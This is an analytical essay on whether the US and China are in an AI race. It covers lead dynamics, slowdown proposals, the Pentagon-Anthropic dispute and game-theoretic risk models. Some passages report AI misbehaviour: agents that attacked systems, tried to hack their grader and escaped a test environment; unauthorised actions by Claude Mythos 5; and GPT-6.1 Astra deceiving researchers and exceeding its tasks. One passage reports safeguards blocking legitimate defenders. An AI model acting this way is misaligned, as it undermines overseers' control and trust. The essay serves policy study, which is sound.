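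China's leaders have also treated AI as a contest between nations for years. The 2017 plan aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, a goal that other countries could fairly call a race. In 2018 Xi told the Politburo that AI was a strategic technology and that developing it quickly would help China gain the initiative in global technological competition. In April 2023 the Politburo told officials to pay attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which is often translated as "AGI" but can also mean general-purpose AI such as today's chatbots. The adoption targets in AI Plus therefore do not show that Beijing is indifferent to frontier AI. Officials may just find it easier to set targets for using AI in factories than for making discoveries.

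The Chinese armed forces want AI for the same reasons as the American ones. In a 2019 defence white paper, China predicted that warfare would become "intelligent". The US Commerce Department has put Zhipu on its list of restricted companies, and the House committees devote an annex of their report to the firm and the Chinese army's Cyberspace Force. The Center for a New American Security judges that leading Chinese models can already help analyse intelligence and plan operations, although delays and power use have kept the military from deploying them widely.

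A country can also be in a race without announcing it. During the Second World War the Soviet Union worked on an atomic bomb in secret, and it tested one in 1949, four years after the United States. Beijing could also conceal an AGI programme, or start one late. China already has strong laboratories and plenty of electricity, and by Graylin's count it produces about half of the world's AI researchers, though many work abroad. It could therefore change course quickly if AGI began to look possible and decisive.

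The atomic bomb also illustrates the opposite mistake. American scientists began work on it largely because they feared a German bomb, but by 1942 the German army had given up on building one in time for the war. American intelligence confirmed this only late in the war, when the American project no longer depended on that fear. Governments therefore need better evidence of a rival's progress than the rival's silence or their own fears.

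Compute provides some of that evidence. A crash programme to reach AGI would probably need enormous clusters of advanced chips, which are hard to hide completely, and a government running one would want every good chip it could buy. Beijing's reluctance to let companies buy the H200 counts against such a programme in early 2026, but doesn't rule out a slower one that relies on Chinese chips. On present evidence, some Chinese companies are racing for AGI with the state's approval and support, but the state has not made AGI its overriding aim.

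### Which parts of the rivalry are a race

Domestic use of AI is mostly not a race. A hospital in Ohio that uses AI to diagnose cancer earlier loses nothing when a hospital in Chengdu does the same. Factories that export are an exception, since a Chinese carmaker that cuts costs with better robots can take customers from an American one.

The contest for foreign customers and developers fits the idea of a race much better. Both governments want other countries to build on their technology, and a ministry that adopts one country's system needs the other's less. The House committees report that China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and they regard the spread of open-weight models as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent. Graylin thinks the spread grew out of commercial competition, with Alibaba giving its models away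 to sell cloud services, DeepSeek to attract researchers and MiniMax to win developers. Both accounts could be true if the firms acted first and the state then backed what worked. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that America's bet on frontier models could be losing ground to cheaper open-weight models. A better frontier model would help America in this contest only if foreign customers could afford it and trusted the supplier.

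The two countries are in something close to an arms race over chips. China is trying to make its own advanced chips before the lack of foreign ones does lasting damage, and the United States is trying to slow it down. Their armed forces are in a literal arms race, but having the newest model is only part of it. Graylin writes that certifying a model for secret work in the United States can take more than a year, and that planners reportedly used a 20-month-old Claude model for operations against Iran. An army with a slightly weaker model could be better equipped if it put that model into service a year sooner.

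At the frontier, the race is more between companies than countries. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would compete with one another even if China had no AI industry. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three leading American companies against a changing group of dozens of Chinese laboratories, which also compete fiercely among themselves. These companies are pursuing customers, talent and, in some cases, AGI. Their governments have as much at stake as proponents of the race argument claim only if a lead of several months would bring lasting power.

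## What a Chinese lead would mean and what winning might cost

Most estimates put Chinese frontier models four to eight months behind American ones. A lead that short would not normally change the balance of power between two large countries, so anyone who expects it to bring lasting dominance must believe it will grow. The usual account is that the leader uses its AI to speed up AI research, which widens the lead. The wider lead then brings military, cyber or economic superiority, which the leader uses to stop rivals from catching up, and this would give it a decisive strategic advantage. The reasoning applies equally to either country, so it supports both the fear of a Chinese lead and the hope for an American one.

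### From a technical lead to lasting power

There is good evidence that AI now speeds up AI research. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. Leicht and Singer (2026) report in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that researchers increasingly find their models helping them develop better ones. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei has an interest in making AI sound powerful, since his company is ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares. But Amodei was using the claim to argue for slowing down.

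The speed-up is limited because AI cannot shorten every part of the work. Suppose researchers spend half their time thinking and writing code, and the other half waiting for experiments to run on a fixed number of chips. If AI makes the thinking and coding ten times as fast, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast. AI could reduce the waiting by choosing better experiments, but a country with more chips can also run more experiments at once. That favours the United States, which has more chips, and makes a runaway Chinese lead less likely than a runaway American one.

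Faster research does not by itself give the leader a permanent lead. A follower that reaches the same stage seven months later and then speeds up in the same way stays seven months behind, although the gap in ability between their models widens during those months. The leader can stay ahead permanently only if it makes discoveries that others cannot copy. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* lists whether others can copy the leader's advances as one of three questions on which AI strategy depends. The other two are whether progress will accelerate or level off and whether China is really racing for the frontier.

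Graylin argues that copying is easy and that models are becoming interchangeable. He reports that the Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year of 2026 came within a few per cent of the leading American ones at about a tenth of the price. He adds that small versions of Alibaba's Qwen can run on an iPhone and perform about as well as the frontier models of a year earlier. He also cites as evidence that the favourite model on the coding tool Cursor changes almost every month.

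The Cursor figures are better evidence that no laboratory can hold the lead than that no country can, because the United States stays ahead when one American company takes first place from another. The figures also cover only models on sale, so a laboratory could pull ahead without its customers noticing if it kept its best model for its own researchers. People who believe in a decisive advantage worry about this case most.

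A lead in models turns into superiority fastest in cyberwarfare, where the weapon is software. Graylin calls such advantages highly temporary because OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 matched Anthropic's Mythos on new tests of cyber ability. But both models are American, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 was still far behind the best American models in the British and American governments' tests of cyberattacks. A half-year lead could do lasting harm, since an attacker could use it to break into power grids or weapons systems and leave hidden ways back in.

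Other kinds of superiority take longer. An army has to certify a model, build equipment around it and train people to use it. Economic superiority would also require a head start of many years. If AI raised the leader's annual growth from 3 to 10 per cent and the rival caught up a year later, the leader's economy would have grown by about 7 per cent relative to the rival's. If the rival took ten years to catch up, the leader's economy would have nearly doubled relative to the rival's.

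The least certain part of the account is that the leader could shut rivals out for good. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for only four years and did not use it to prevent the Soviet Union from building a bomb. Graylin thinks the first country to reach superintelligence would face a similar choice. Unless it was willing to launch an all-out attack on its rival with an untested system, its advantage could disappear within weeks or months. He expects that even a successful attack would bring devastating retaliation.

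Believers in a decisive advantage can reply that AI might make quieter methods possible. A country with far better hackers could sabotage its rival's training runs and chip factories, or find the submarines that make nuclear retaliation certain. Past sabotage has only delayed rivals, as when the Stuxnet computer worm wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2010 and set back Iran's nuclear programme without ending it. Far more capable AI might do better, but nobody can test this in advance.

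A brief advantage can still have terrible results. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*, a podcast about an essay by Sebastian Mallaby, a speaker recalls that the only country to drop atomic bombs did so while no other country had them. The United States' four-year monopoly did not give it lasting control of the world, but its bombs devastated Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The evidence so far therefore fits Senator Coons's warning of cyberattacks and stronger Chinese weapons better than Bessent's claim that there would be "no day after tomorrow". Bessent would be right only if recursive self-improvement proved fast and hard to copy, and if the leader was prepared to use its gains against its rivals.

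### Amodei's plan to slow down without losing the lead

Amodei fears a Chinese lead but also wants the industry to slow down. His September essay gives two reasons for slowing. The first is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack into the program grading their performance. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The second reason is recursive self-improvement, which he thinks could advance AI faster than people can learn to understand and control it.

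He does not propose to stop training models. Under his plan, each frontier company would first give independent evaluators much the same access as employees. Anthropic has committed to do this whatever other companies do. Companies in democracies would also agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Their governments would help, because some of this coordination is legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as each side could verify the other's compliance.

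Because he fears a Chinese lead, Amodei concludes that the democracies can slow AI development by themselves only by as much as they are ahead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes him endorsing Bessent's view that such a lead would be a "grave danger", for two reasons. He expects projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party to take risks with alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend) that American companies carefully avoid. He also thinks those projects could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones, even if they had no accident.

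That limit makes the plan hard to carry out. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger. If the American lead is four to eight months, his rule allows a delay of at most that length, and using all of it would leave the two countries level. The rest of the year or two would have to come from a larger American lead or from Chinese agreement to slow down as well.

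This helps explain why an essay about slowing AI also calls for stricter measures against China. Amodei asked Washington to withhold powerful AI chips and chip-making equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on China's remote use of data centres abroad, according to Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. That is a fair description of the plan, though a government can restrict a rival's weapons and negotiate with it at the same time. Leavy (2026) attacked Amodei from the opposite side in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

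Amodei went further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He says that stopping AI is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", but he proposes a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, the process that is supposed to turn a small lead into a decisive one. An American government that passed such a law would give up its best chance of dominating China, and would need some assurance that China was not using the same process to dominate America.

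### Bauschard's questions

Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter about education and AI, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he complains that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without explaining how it would come about. Bauschard asks what China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and who would control the winning system.

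He points out that the United States could have the model that solves the hardest mathematical problems while China uses AI in more factories, hospitals and government offices. He thinks a lead becomes dangerous when it lets one country do something specific to the other. His example is a Chinese system that could attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways American systems could not detect, counter or recover from. To judge such a threat, officials would need to know whether the system worked outside a benchmark, whether China could deploy it widely and whether the advantage would last beyond the next model release. Intelligence agencies could investigate these questions, but the question of who is ahead in AI has no single answer.

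Bauschard also warns against measuring national power by how a country's AI models rank. To turn a good model into a fleet of drones, a country needs minerals, factories, energy, engineers and military units that know how to use the drones. This weakens the claim that the best model decides everything, but it does less to answer Amodei's fear about drones. China already makes most of the world's small drones, so it could probably put better software into large numbers of them sooner than the United States could.

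Bauschard's most serious objection is that Amodei warns of AI escaping human control but then assumes, when he turns to China, that the same systems will obey the state that built them. This is not quite fair, because Amodei's first reason for fearing a Chinese lead is that Chinese developers might lose control. His assumption about the United States is weaker. He writes that American companies are carefully preventing these risks, but an American company's failure to prevent one partly prompted his essay.

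If American developers could also lose control of their systems, the race argument is incomplete unless it includes the risk of hurrying. Suppose haste lowers the chance of a dangerous Chinese lead by 10 percentage points but raises the chance of an uncontrollable American system by 2 points. Haste is then worthwhile only if losing control would be less than five times as bad as the Chinese lead. It therefore makes more sense to someone who expects a Chinese lead to be permanent and an AI accident to be containable than to someone who expects the reverse. Nobody has reliable figures for any of this.

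### Chinese surveillance

Defenders of the race argument have a stronger case when they say that the leader's political system matters. In Xinjiang, in western China, police combined camera footage, checkpoint records, phone data and personal files in a single system. Human Rights Watch examined the police's mobile app in 2019 and found that officers were investigating people for reasons such as using too much electricity or no longer using a smartphone. By common estimates, the authorities sent a million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims to detention camps. In 2022, the United Nations human rights office said that China's treatment of them might amount to crimes against humanity.

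Chinese companies also sell monitoring technology abroad. In 2019 Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, counted 63 countries with AI surveillance technology from Chinese companies and 32 with it from American ones. American companies sell to some unpleasant customers too, but doing so can expose them to hostile press coverage, lawsuits and pressure from members of Congress, little of which Chinese companies face at home.

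Some defenders worry about Chinese influence on the AI that other countries use. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, said on a Carnegie Endowment podcast that if China dominated the world's AI, it would build models "with CCP characteristics". Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies must lead because the leading countries can shape the rules and norms for AI. This gives people outside the United States a reason to prefer an American lead even if nobody gains a decisive advantage.

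It is less clear how much China's ability to repress people depends on being first in AI. The police in Xinjiang built their system years before ChatGPT, when few people thought China led the world in AI. *China is using American AI against the U.S.* (Crovitz, 2025) describes a more recent case, in which a Chinese security agent asked an AI model to plan a system that would combine police records with live transport data to track Uyghurs. Crovitz, who works for Palantir, presents this as an example of China's use of American AI. The case is a reason for American companies to watch their customers more closely, but it also shows that the Chinese state can use AI in this way without winning the race.

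More capable AI could still make repression much cheaper. East Germany's secret police employed about 90,000 people and relied on even more informers to watch a population of 16 million, and they still could not read everything. AI can read every message, around the clock. China's existing models are probably good enough for much of this work. An American lead would therefore do little for people in Xinjiang, though it might prevent Beijing from coercing people elsewhere.

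### Bellafiore and the security dilemma

An American lead is preferable partly because the United States limits what its government may do to its own citizens, so winning is worth less if it requires abandoning those limits. In *We could win the AI war and still lose*, published on Fox News's website, Maginnis (2026) makes this point from the right, warning that Americans are building a threat themselves faster than they are deciding on rules for it.

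Robert Bellafiore gives this worry a theoretical basis in *Eat Your AI Slop or China Wins*, his 2025 essay for The New Atlantis. He starts from the security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis described in a 1978 paper. A country that arms itself for protection makes its neighbour less safe. The neighbour cannot be sure of the first country's intentions, so it arms too, which seems to confirm the first country's fears. Both can end up poorer and closer to a war that neither wanted.

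AI could produce an ordinary military security dilemma. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of the magazine Foreign Policy. The report warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort before the United States could make its advantage durable. Henry Kissinger and his co-authors, among them Eric Schmidt, expected "a security dilemma of existential nature" once states believed that AGI would decide who holds power. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* quotes this prediction and calls their book's account riddled with contradiction. But the dilemma could arise even if AGI would not be decisive, as long as each government feared that the other thought it would be.

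Bellafiore extends the dilemma to technology in general. An arms race mainly endangers other countries, but a race to adopt technology can also harm a country's own people, who may lose jobs, skills and traditions while their government gains more power over them. A country that refuses the technology out of concern for its citizens may fall under the power of one that has no such concern. Bellafiore uses the example of Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, whose characters destroy their machines. Butler had to place them in a remote valley because their neighbours would have conquered them anywhere else.

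Bellafiore uses this to explain why the race argument is so hard to answer. If America must accelerate whatever happens, its supporters don't need to show that AI will be good for Americans. Mass unemployment and people who can no longer function without ChatGPT would simply be the price of security. He therefore refuses to dismiss Andreessen and Altman as lobbyists looking for favours, and thinks that they have identified a real problem. He also takes the danger from China seriously, imagining a world of predictive policing and a global credit system that shuts disobedient people out of their bank accounts. (China today has no single score of that kind. Its national blacklists mainly punish people who ignore court judgments, for instance by stopping them from buying plane tickets.)

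The dilemma is less severe than Bellafiore makes it because a country can adopt some technologies and restrict others. Jervis argued in the same 1978 paper that the security dilemma eases when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, since each can then protect itself without threatening the other. A similar distinction applies inside a country. Software that finds flaws in the power grid protects Americans from China, and Congress could restrict chatbots that keep teenagers awake until three in the morning without weakening the armed forces. The difficult cases are technologies that help against a foreign enemy but also threaten freedom at home, such as tools for searching enormous amounts of personal data.

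### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon and Anthropic have fought over two such uses, autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company relaxed its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited using its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

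In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, announced a strategy to "accelerate America's military AI dominance" (quoted by Quaranto, who writes on peace policy) and told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts what followed, based on the court's opinion. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the new terms. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that Claude presented "a significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

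A good democratic argument supports the Pentagon's position. Elected legislators decide what soldiers and intelligence officers may do, and a private company that adds its own prohibitions is making policy without being elected. Commanders also have reason to dislike a tool whose supplier might object to how they use it. Hegseth could have opposed a contract that let a company forbid mass surveillance for these reasons, even if he did not want to conduct it.

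Anthropic's position is stronger than it first appears because "lawful" covers a great deal. Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which does not necessarily require a person to approve each strike. The Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged in 2021 that it had bought Americans' phone location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. Congress wrote most surveillance law before a machine could combine such records into a file on every citizen. A supplier that refuses to help build those files is setting a limit that legislators have not yet considered.

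The courts have so far split over the two legal designations the government relied on. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of them unlawful. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk under a 2018 law on supply chains. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

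The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, criticises the ruling in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for leaving contractors less certain of what counts as a risk. Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic, and one supported the government. Anthropic's supporters included retired military officers, Catholic theologians, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google. The Foundation for American Innovation, which promoted Bellafiore's essay on its website, also supported Anthropic.

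The case partly supports Bellafiore's fear. The US government, seeking military dominance in AI, excluded Anthropic after the company refused to drop limits on surveillance and autonomous killing. One reason to prefer an American lead is that American companies can refuse such demands, while a 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. After refusing, Anthropic sued the government, won in one court, stayed in business and later joined the White House's voluntary accord on AI. A Chinese company could not have done the same. The United States has increased the penalty for refusing, which is a real loss, but its system is still far from China's.

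The Pentagon's decision is also hard to reconcile with the race argument. If a lead of a few months could decide the future, a military would want every leading model it could get, yet the Pentagon gave up Claude over a contract clause. It can buy from other American companies, so the military loss may be small. But in that case, the country can let a supplier keep a few prohibitions without losing much.

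On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). It also said that the Pentagon had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would settle only the question of when the government may exclude a supplier. The Pentagon could still use another company's AI to watch Americans in any way the law allows, unless Congress changes the law.

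## Whether American restraint would hand China the lead

Defenders of the race argument assume that American restraint would slow only America. Many engineers who want AI to slow down partly share this worry. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development. They accepted that no laboratory could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the laboratories' position to the prisoner's dilemma. In that dilemma, two parties would both gain by cooperating but each has a reason not to, so the comparison fits only if racing is fairly safe.

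### A game between two countries

Suppose the United States and China each decide once whether to race or hold back, without knowing the other's decision. The scores below are illustrative. Higher is better, and the American score comes first in each pair.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States scores 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States scores 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better either way. China faces the same choice, so both race and score 2, although each would score 3 if both held back. With these scores, the race argument is right that a country should not hold back alone.

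The table leaves out the possibility that racing ends in a disaster for both countries, such as the loss of control over a powerful AI system. Suppose there is a chance p of such a disaster if one or both countries race, and that it scores 0 for each. Every score that involves racing is then multiplied by (1 − p). If the rival holds back, racing scores 4(1 − p), which is less than the 3 for holding back once p is above 1/4. If the rival races, racing scores 2(1 − p) and holding back scores 1 − p, so racing is still better.

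Once the risk is above one in four, each country does best by doing whatever the other does. The game is then a version of the stag hunt, which Graylin used to describe the two countries' strategies, and each country's choice depends on how much it trusts the other. If q is the chance that China will hold back, the United States does better by holding back when q is greater than (1 − p)/3p. At a 30 per cent risk of disaster, the United States would need to be about 78 per cent sure that China will hold back. At a 40 per cent risk it would need to be 50 per cent sure, and at a 50 per cent risk, 33 per cent.

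These thresholds depend on how bad each outcome is. Someone who thinks a disaster would be far worse than losing the race might score it at −16 instead of 0. Holding back would then be the best reply to a rival that holds back if the risk of disaster exceeded 5 per cent. Someone who agrees with Bessent that a Chinese win would be final might lower the loser's score from 1 to 0. With disaster still scored at 0 and its risk at 40 per cent, the United States would then need to be two-thirds sure that China would hold back before doing so itself.

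The game also assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If each racer instead has an independent chance p of causing a disaster, the probability that two racers avoid one is (1 − p)². When p is above one half, holding back is better even if the rival races. Few governments are likely to be that pessimistic, but "China will race anyway" is not always a sufficient reason to race.

Real governments can also change course. A country that sees its rival start racing can start racing again too, and loses only the ground it gave up in the meantime. The further ahead it was, the more ground it can lose without falling behind.

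### Racing to the Precipice

Countries and companies can also choose how carefully to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a simple model of that choice. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working as intended and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

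A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it puts on a rival's success depends on enmity, e, which runs from 0, where the team does not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own.

The calculation is simplest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ, where µ measures how much skill matters relative to cutting safety. Beating an equally careful rival is worth s times e, the enmity between teams. But the cut also raises the risk of disaster by ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway. With n teams, that is one case in n. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en), so teams choose that level, or complete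 safety if the figure is above 1. Teams are therefore more careful when skill matters more, when they dislike each other less and when there are fewer of them. With µ at 2 and full enmity, two teams choose complete safety, but five choose a safety level of 0.4 and run a 60 per cent risk of disaster.

The model's surprising result is that knowledge can be dangerous. For two teams with µ at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

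| What the teams know | Full enmity (e = 1) | Half enmity (e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 19% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 23% |

In the model, a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble by cutting safety. When everyone's capability is public, the leader has to cut corners if the runner-up is close behind. Private knowledge is not always safer than public knowledge, and the reverse can be true when enmity and µ, the importance of capability relative to risk-taking, are both low. But teams are always safest when they don't know anyone's capability, including their own. If the model is a fair guide, news that a rival has almost caught up, such as July's reports about Kimi K3, tends to lead developers to take more risks.

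Armstrong and colleagues call their model simplified. It assumes that the first powerful AI decides the contest, which is doubtful. It also assumes that all teams feel the same enmity, choose only once, and can't bargain. It excludes enmity above 1, which would mean preferring a disaster to a rival's victory. Because the model isn't based on data, it can show whether a factor raises or lowers the risk, but not how large the risk is.

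It also covers only knowledge of capabilities. In the two-country game, knowing whether the rival is keeping its word makes holding back sensible. An inspector who counts a country's chips reveals both its capabilities and whether it is keeping its word, which might raise one danger while lowering another.

### What a lead allows

When all capabilities are public, the leading team's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity, a lead of 0.25 allows a safety level of only 0.25, but at half enmity the same lead allows 0.5. A country can therefore be more cautious if it gets further ahead or becomes less hostile to its rival. Some policies help with one but hurt the other. Export controls, for example, may lengthen the American lead but also worsen relations with China.

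Most estimates put the American lead in frontier models at four to eight months, about as long as Amodei thinks the democracies could slow down by themselves. By that measure, the American pauses of 2026 gave up little of the lead. A complete two-week stop would use up about a fifteenth of a seven-month lead.

Those pauses were all partial. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August because of the model's skill at cyberattacks, and that a White House official said the company had told the administration voluntarily. Fortune (2026) reported later that month that OpenAI had also paused parts of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, in which its models had escaped a test environment and also hacked four other services. OpenAI's largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, in which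 a model learns by trial and reward, were still on hold.

Anthropic then disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Fortune (2026) reported in September that one reason was Claude Mythos 5's unauthorised actions during a British government security test. In February, Anthropic had withdrawn an earlier promise to stop training models it could not control, arguing that if one developer paused while careless rivals went ahead, the result could be "a world that is less safe". Yet by September both Anthropic and its main competitor had paused.

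### OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, the day before technology executives met Trump at the White House, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that the company needed to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks.

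News outlets disagreed about whether this was a delay or a cancellation. Beaumont called it a delay, but Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI had confirmed it would not release the model. The company was not out of the market for long. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (2026).

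The episode is good evidence against the claim that competition makes restraint impossible. OpenAI gave up a planned release of its most capable model while Anthropic, Google and several Chinese laboratories were trying to beat it, and no Chinese developer took the overall lead as a result. A few days earlier, Altman had told the United Nations Security Council that OpenAI had slowed down before and would do so again. Roytburg (2026) observes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that this undercuts the industry's usual claim to be in a race it cannot leave.

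The delay is weaker evidence that a long slowdown would be safe. It lasted weeks, and it postponed a release rather than stopping research, so OpenAI could keep learning from the model. The company also had a commercial reason to wait, because customers do not want an assistant that deceives them or opens applications without permission. A model that behaved well for customers but would be dangerous if stolen would be a harder test of OpenAI's restraint.

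Companies that support voluntary restraint do not necessarily want governments to require it. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that he cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September, calls for common measurements and incident reporting across countries, but it also lists building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals, which would speed up the process that many of the petition's signatories want to slow. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* went further than common standards and argued for limits on how capable superintelligence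 becomes relative to people.

American caution can occasionally send users to Chinese AI. When Hugging Face was under attack from OpenAI's models, its staff tried to use closed American models for defence, but the models' safeguards blocked them. They fought off the attack with an open Chinese model instead, as chief executive Clement Delangue told the Security Council. This is a small example of what supporters of the race argument fear, though better rules for trusted defenders would solve the problem without removing the safeguards for everyone else.

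### How Chinese developers follow American ones

How quickly China would catch up during an American slowdown depends partly on how much its developers rely on American work. The most accessible of that work is published research. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, in a 2017 paper that anyone could read. A new product can also help rivals who never see the method behind it, by showing them what is possible. OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and kept most of the details secret. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

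Distillation is more direct. A developer sends a large number of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer needs only an account with the stronger model's owner, and avoids much of the costly trial and error by which that model learned. DeepSeek demonstrated the method in January 2025 by training several small models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its own model, R1. One of them did better than a model of the same size that had learned by trial and error.

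American companies say that Chinese rivals have distilled their models. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had done so. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. These are accusations from competitors, and they do not show how much the exchanges improved the Chinese models. A model that has learned to imitate another model's good answers may still do worse than that model on unfamiliar problems.

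Chinese developers also make much of their progress on their own. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin describes a Chinese food delivery company that trained a very large model on about 50,000 Huawei chips, and he puts the model a few months behind the American frontier. He also argues that the shortage of American chips forced DeepSeek to invent more efficient methods. American developers can read about those methods too, so each country learns from the other.

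Chinese developers who rely on American work could still keep gaining for some time during an American pause, because a developer seven months behind has seven months of released American models to study and copy. Their reliance would matter more once they caught up, because they would then have to find the next advance themselves. A short pause would therefore shrink the American lead without necessarily giving it to China.

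The effect also depends on the kind of restraint. If an American company stops training but keeps selling its best model, Chinese developers can go on distilling it. If the company continues its research but withholds the model, they have nothing new to distil, and the real gap may grow. OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra was closer to the second kind. People who worry most about China have less reason to object to delayed releases than to pauses in research, but people who fear recursive self-improvement want above all to slow research.

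Graylin calls the belief that China won't slow down if America does "complete BS". His main evidence is that China already regulates AI more than the United States or even Europe. He says that Chinese authorities have checked 700 or 800 models before release, that China has rules on training data, deepfakes and addictive content, and that AI companies are liable for harm they cause. But much of this checking is for political messages, and Graylin himself says the rules have not slowed Chinese developers much. The rules are therefore better evidence that regulation need not slow AI development much than that Beijing would match an American slowdown.

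Beijing's refusal of H200 chips is better evidence for his view, because a government that does not put AGI above all other goals might be willing to slow down. But China might also continue at its own pace, which would still narrow the gap if America stopped.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was mainly valuable as a precedent. It didn't set up inspections, and neither government gave up much by making it, since neither has an obvious reason to let software start a nuclear war.

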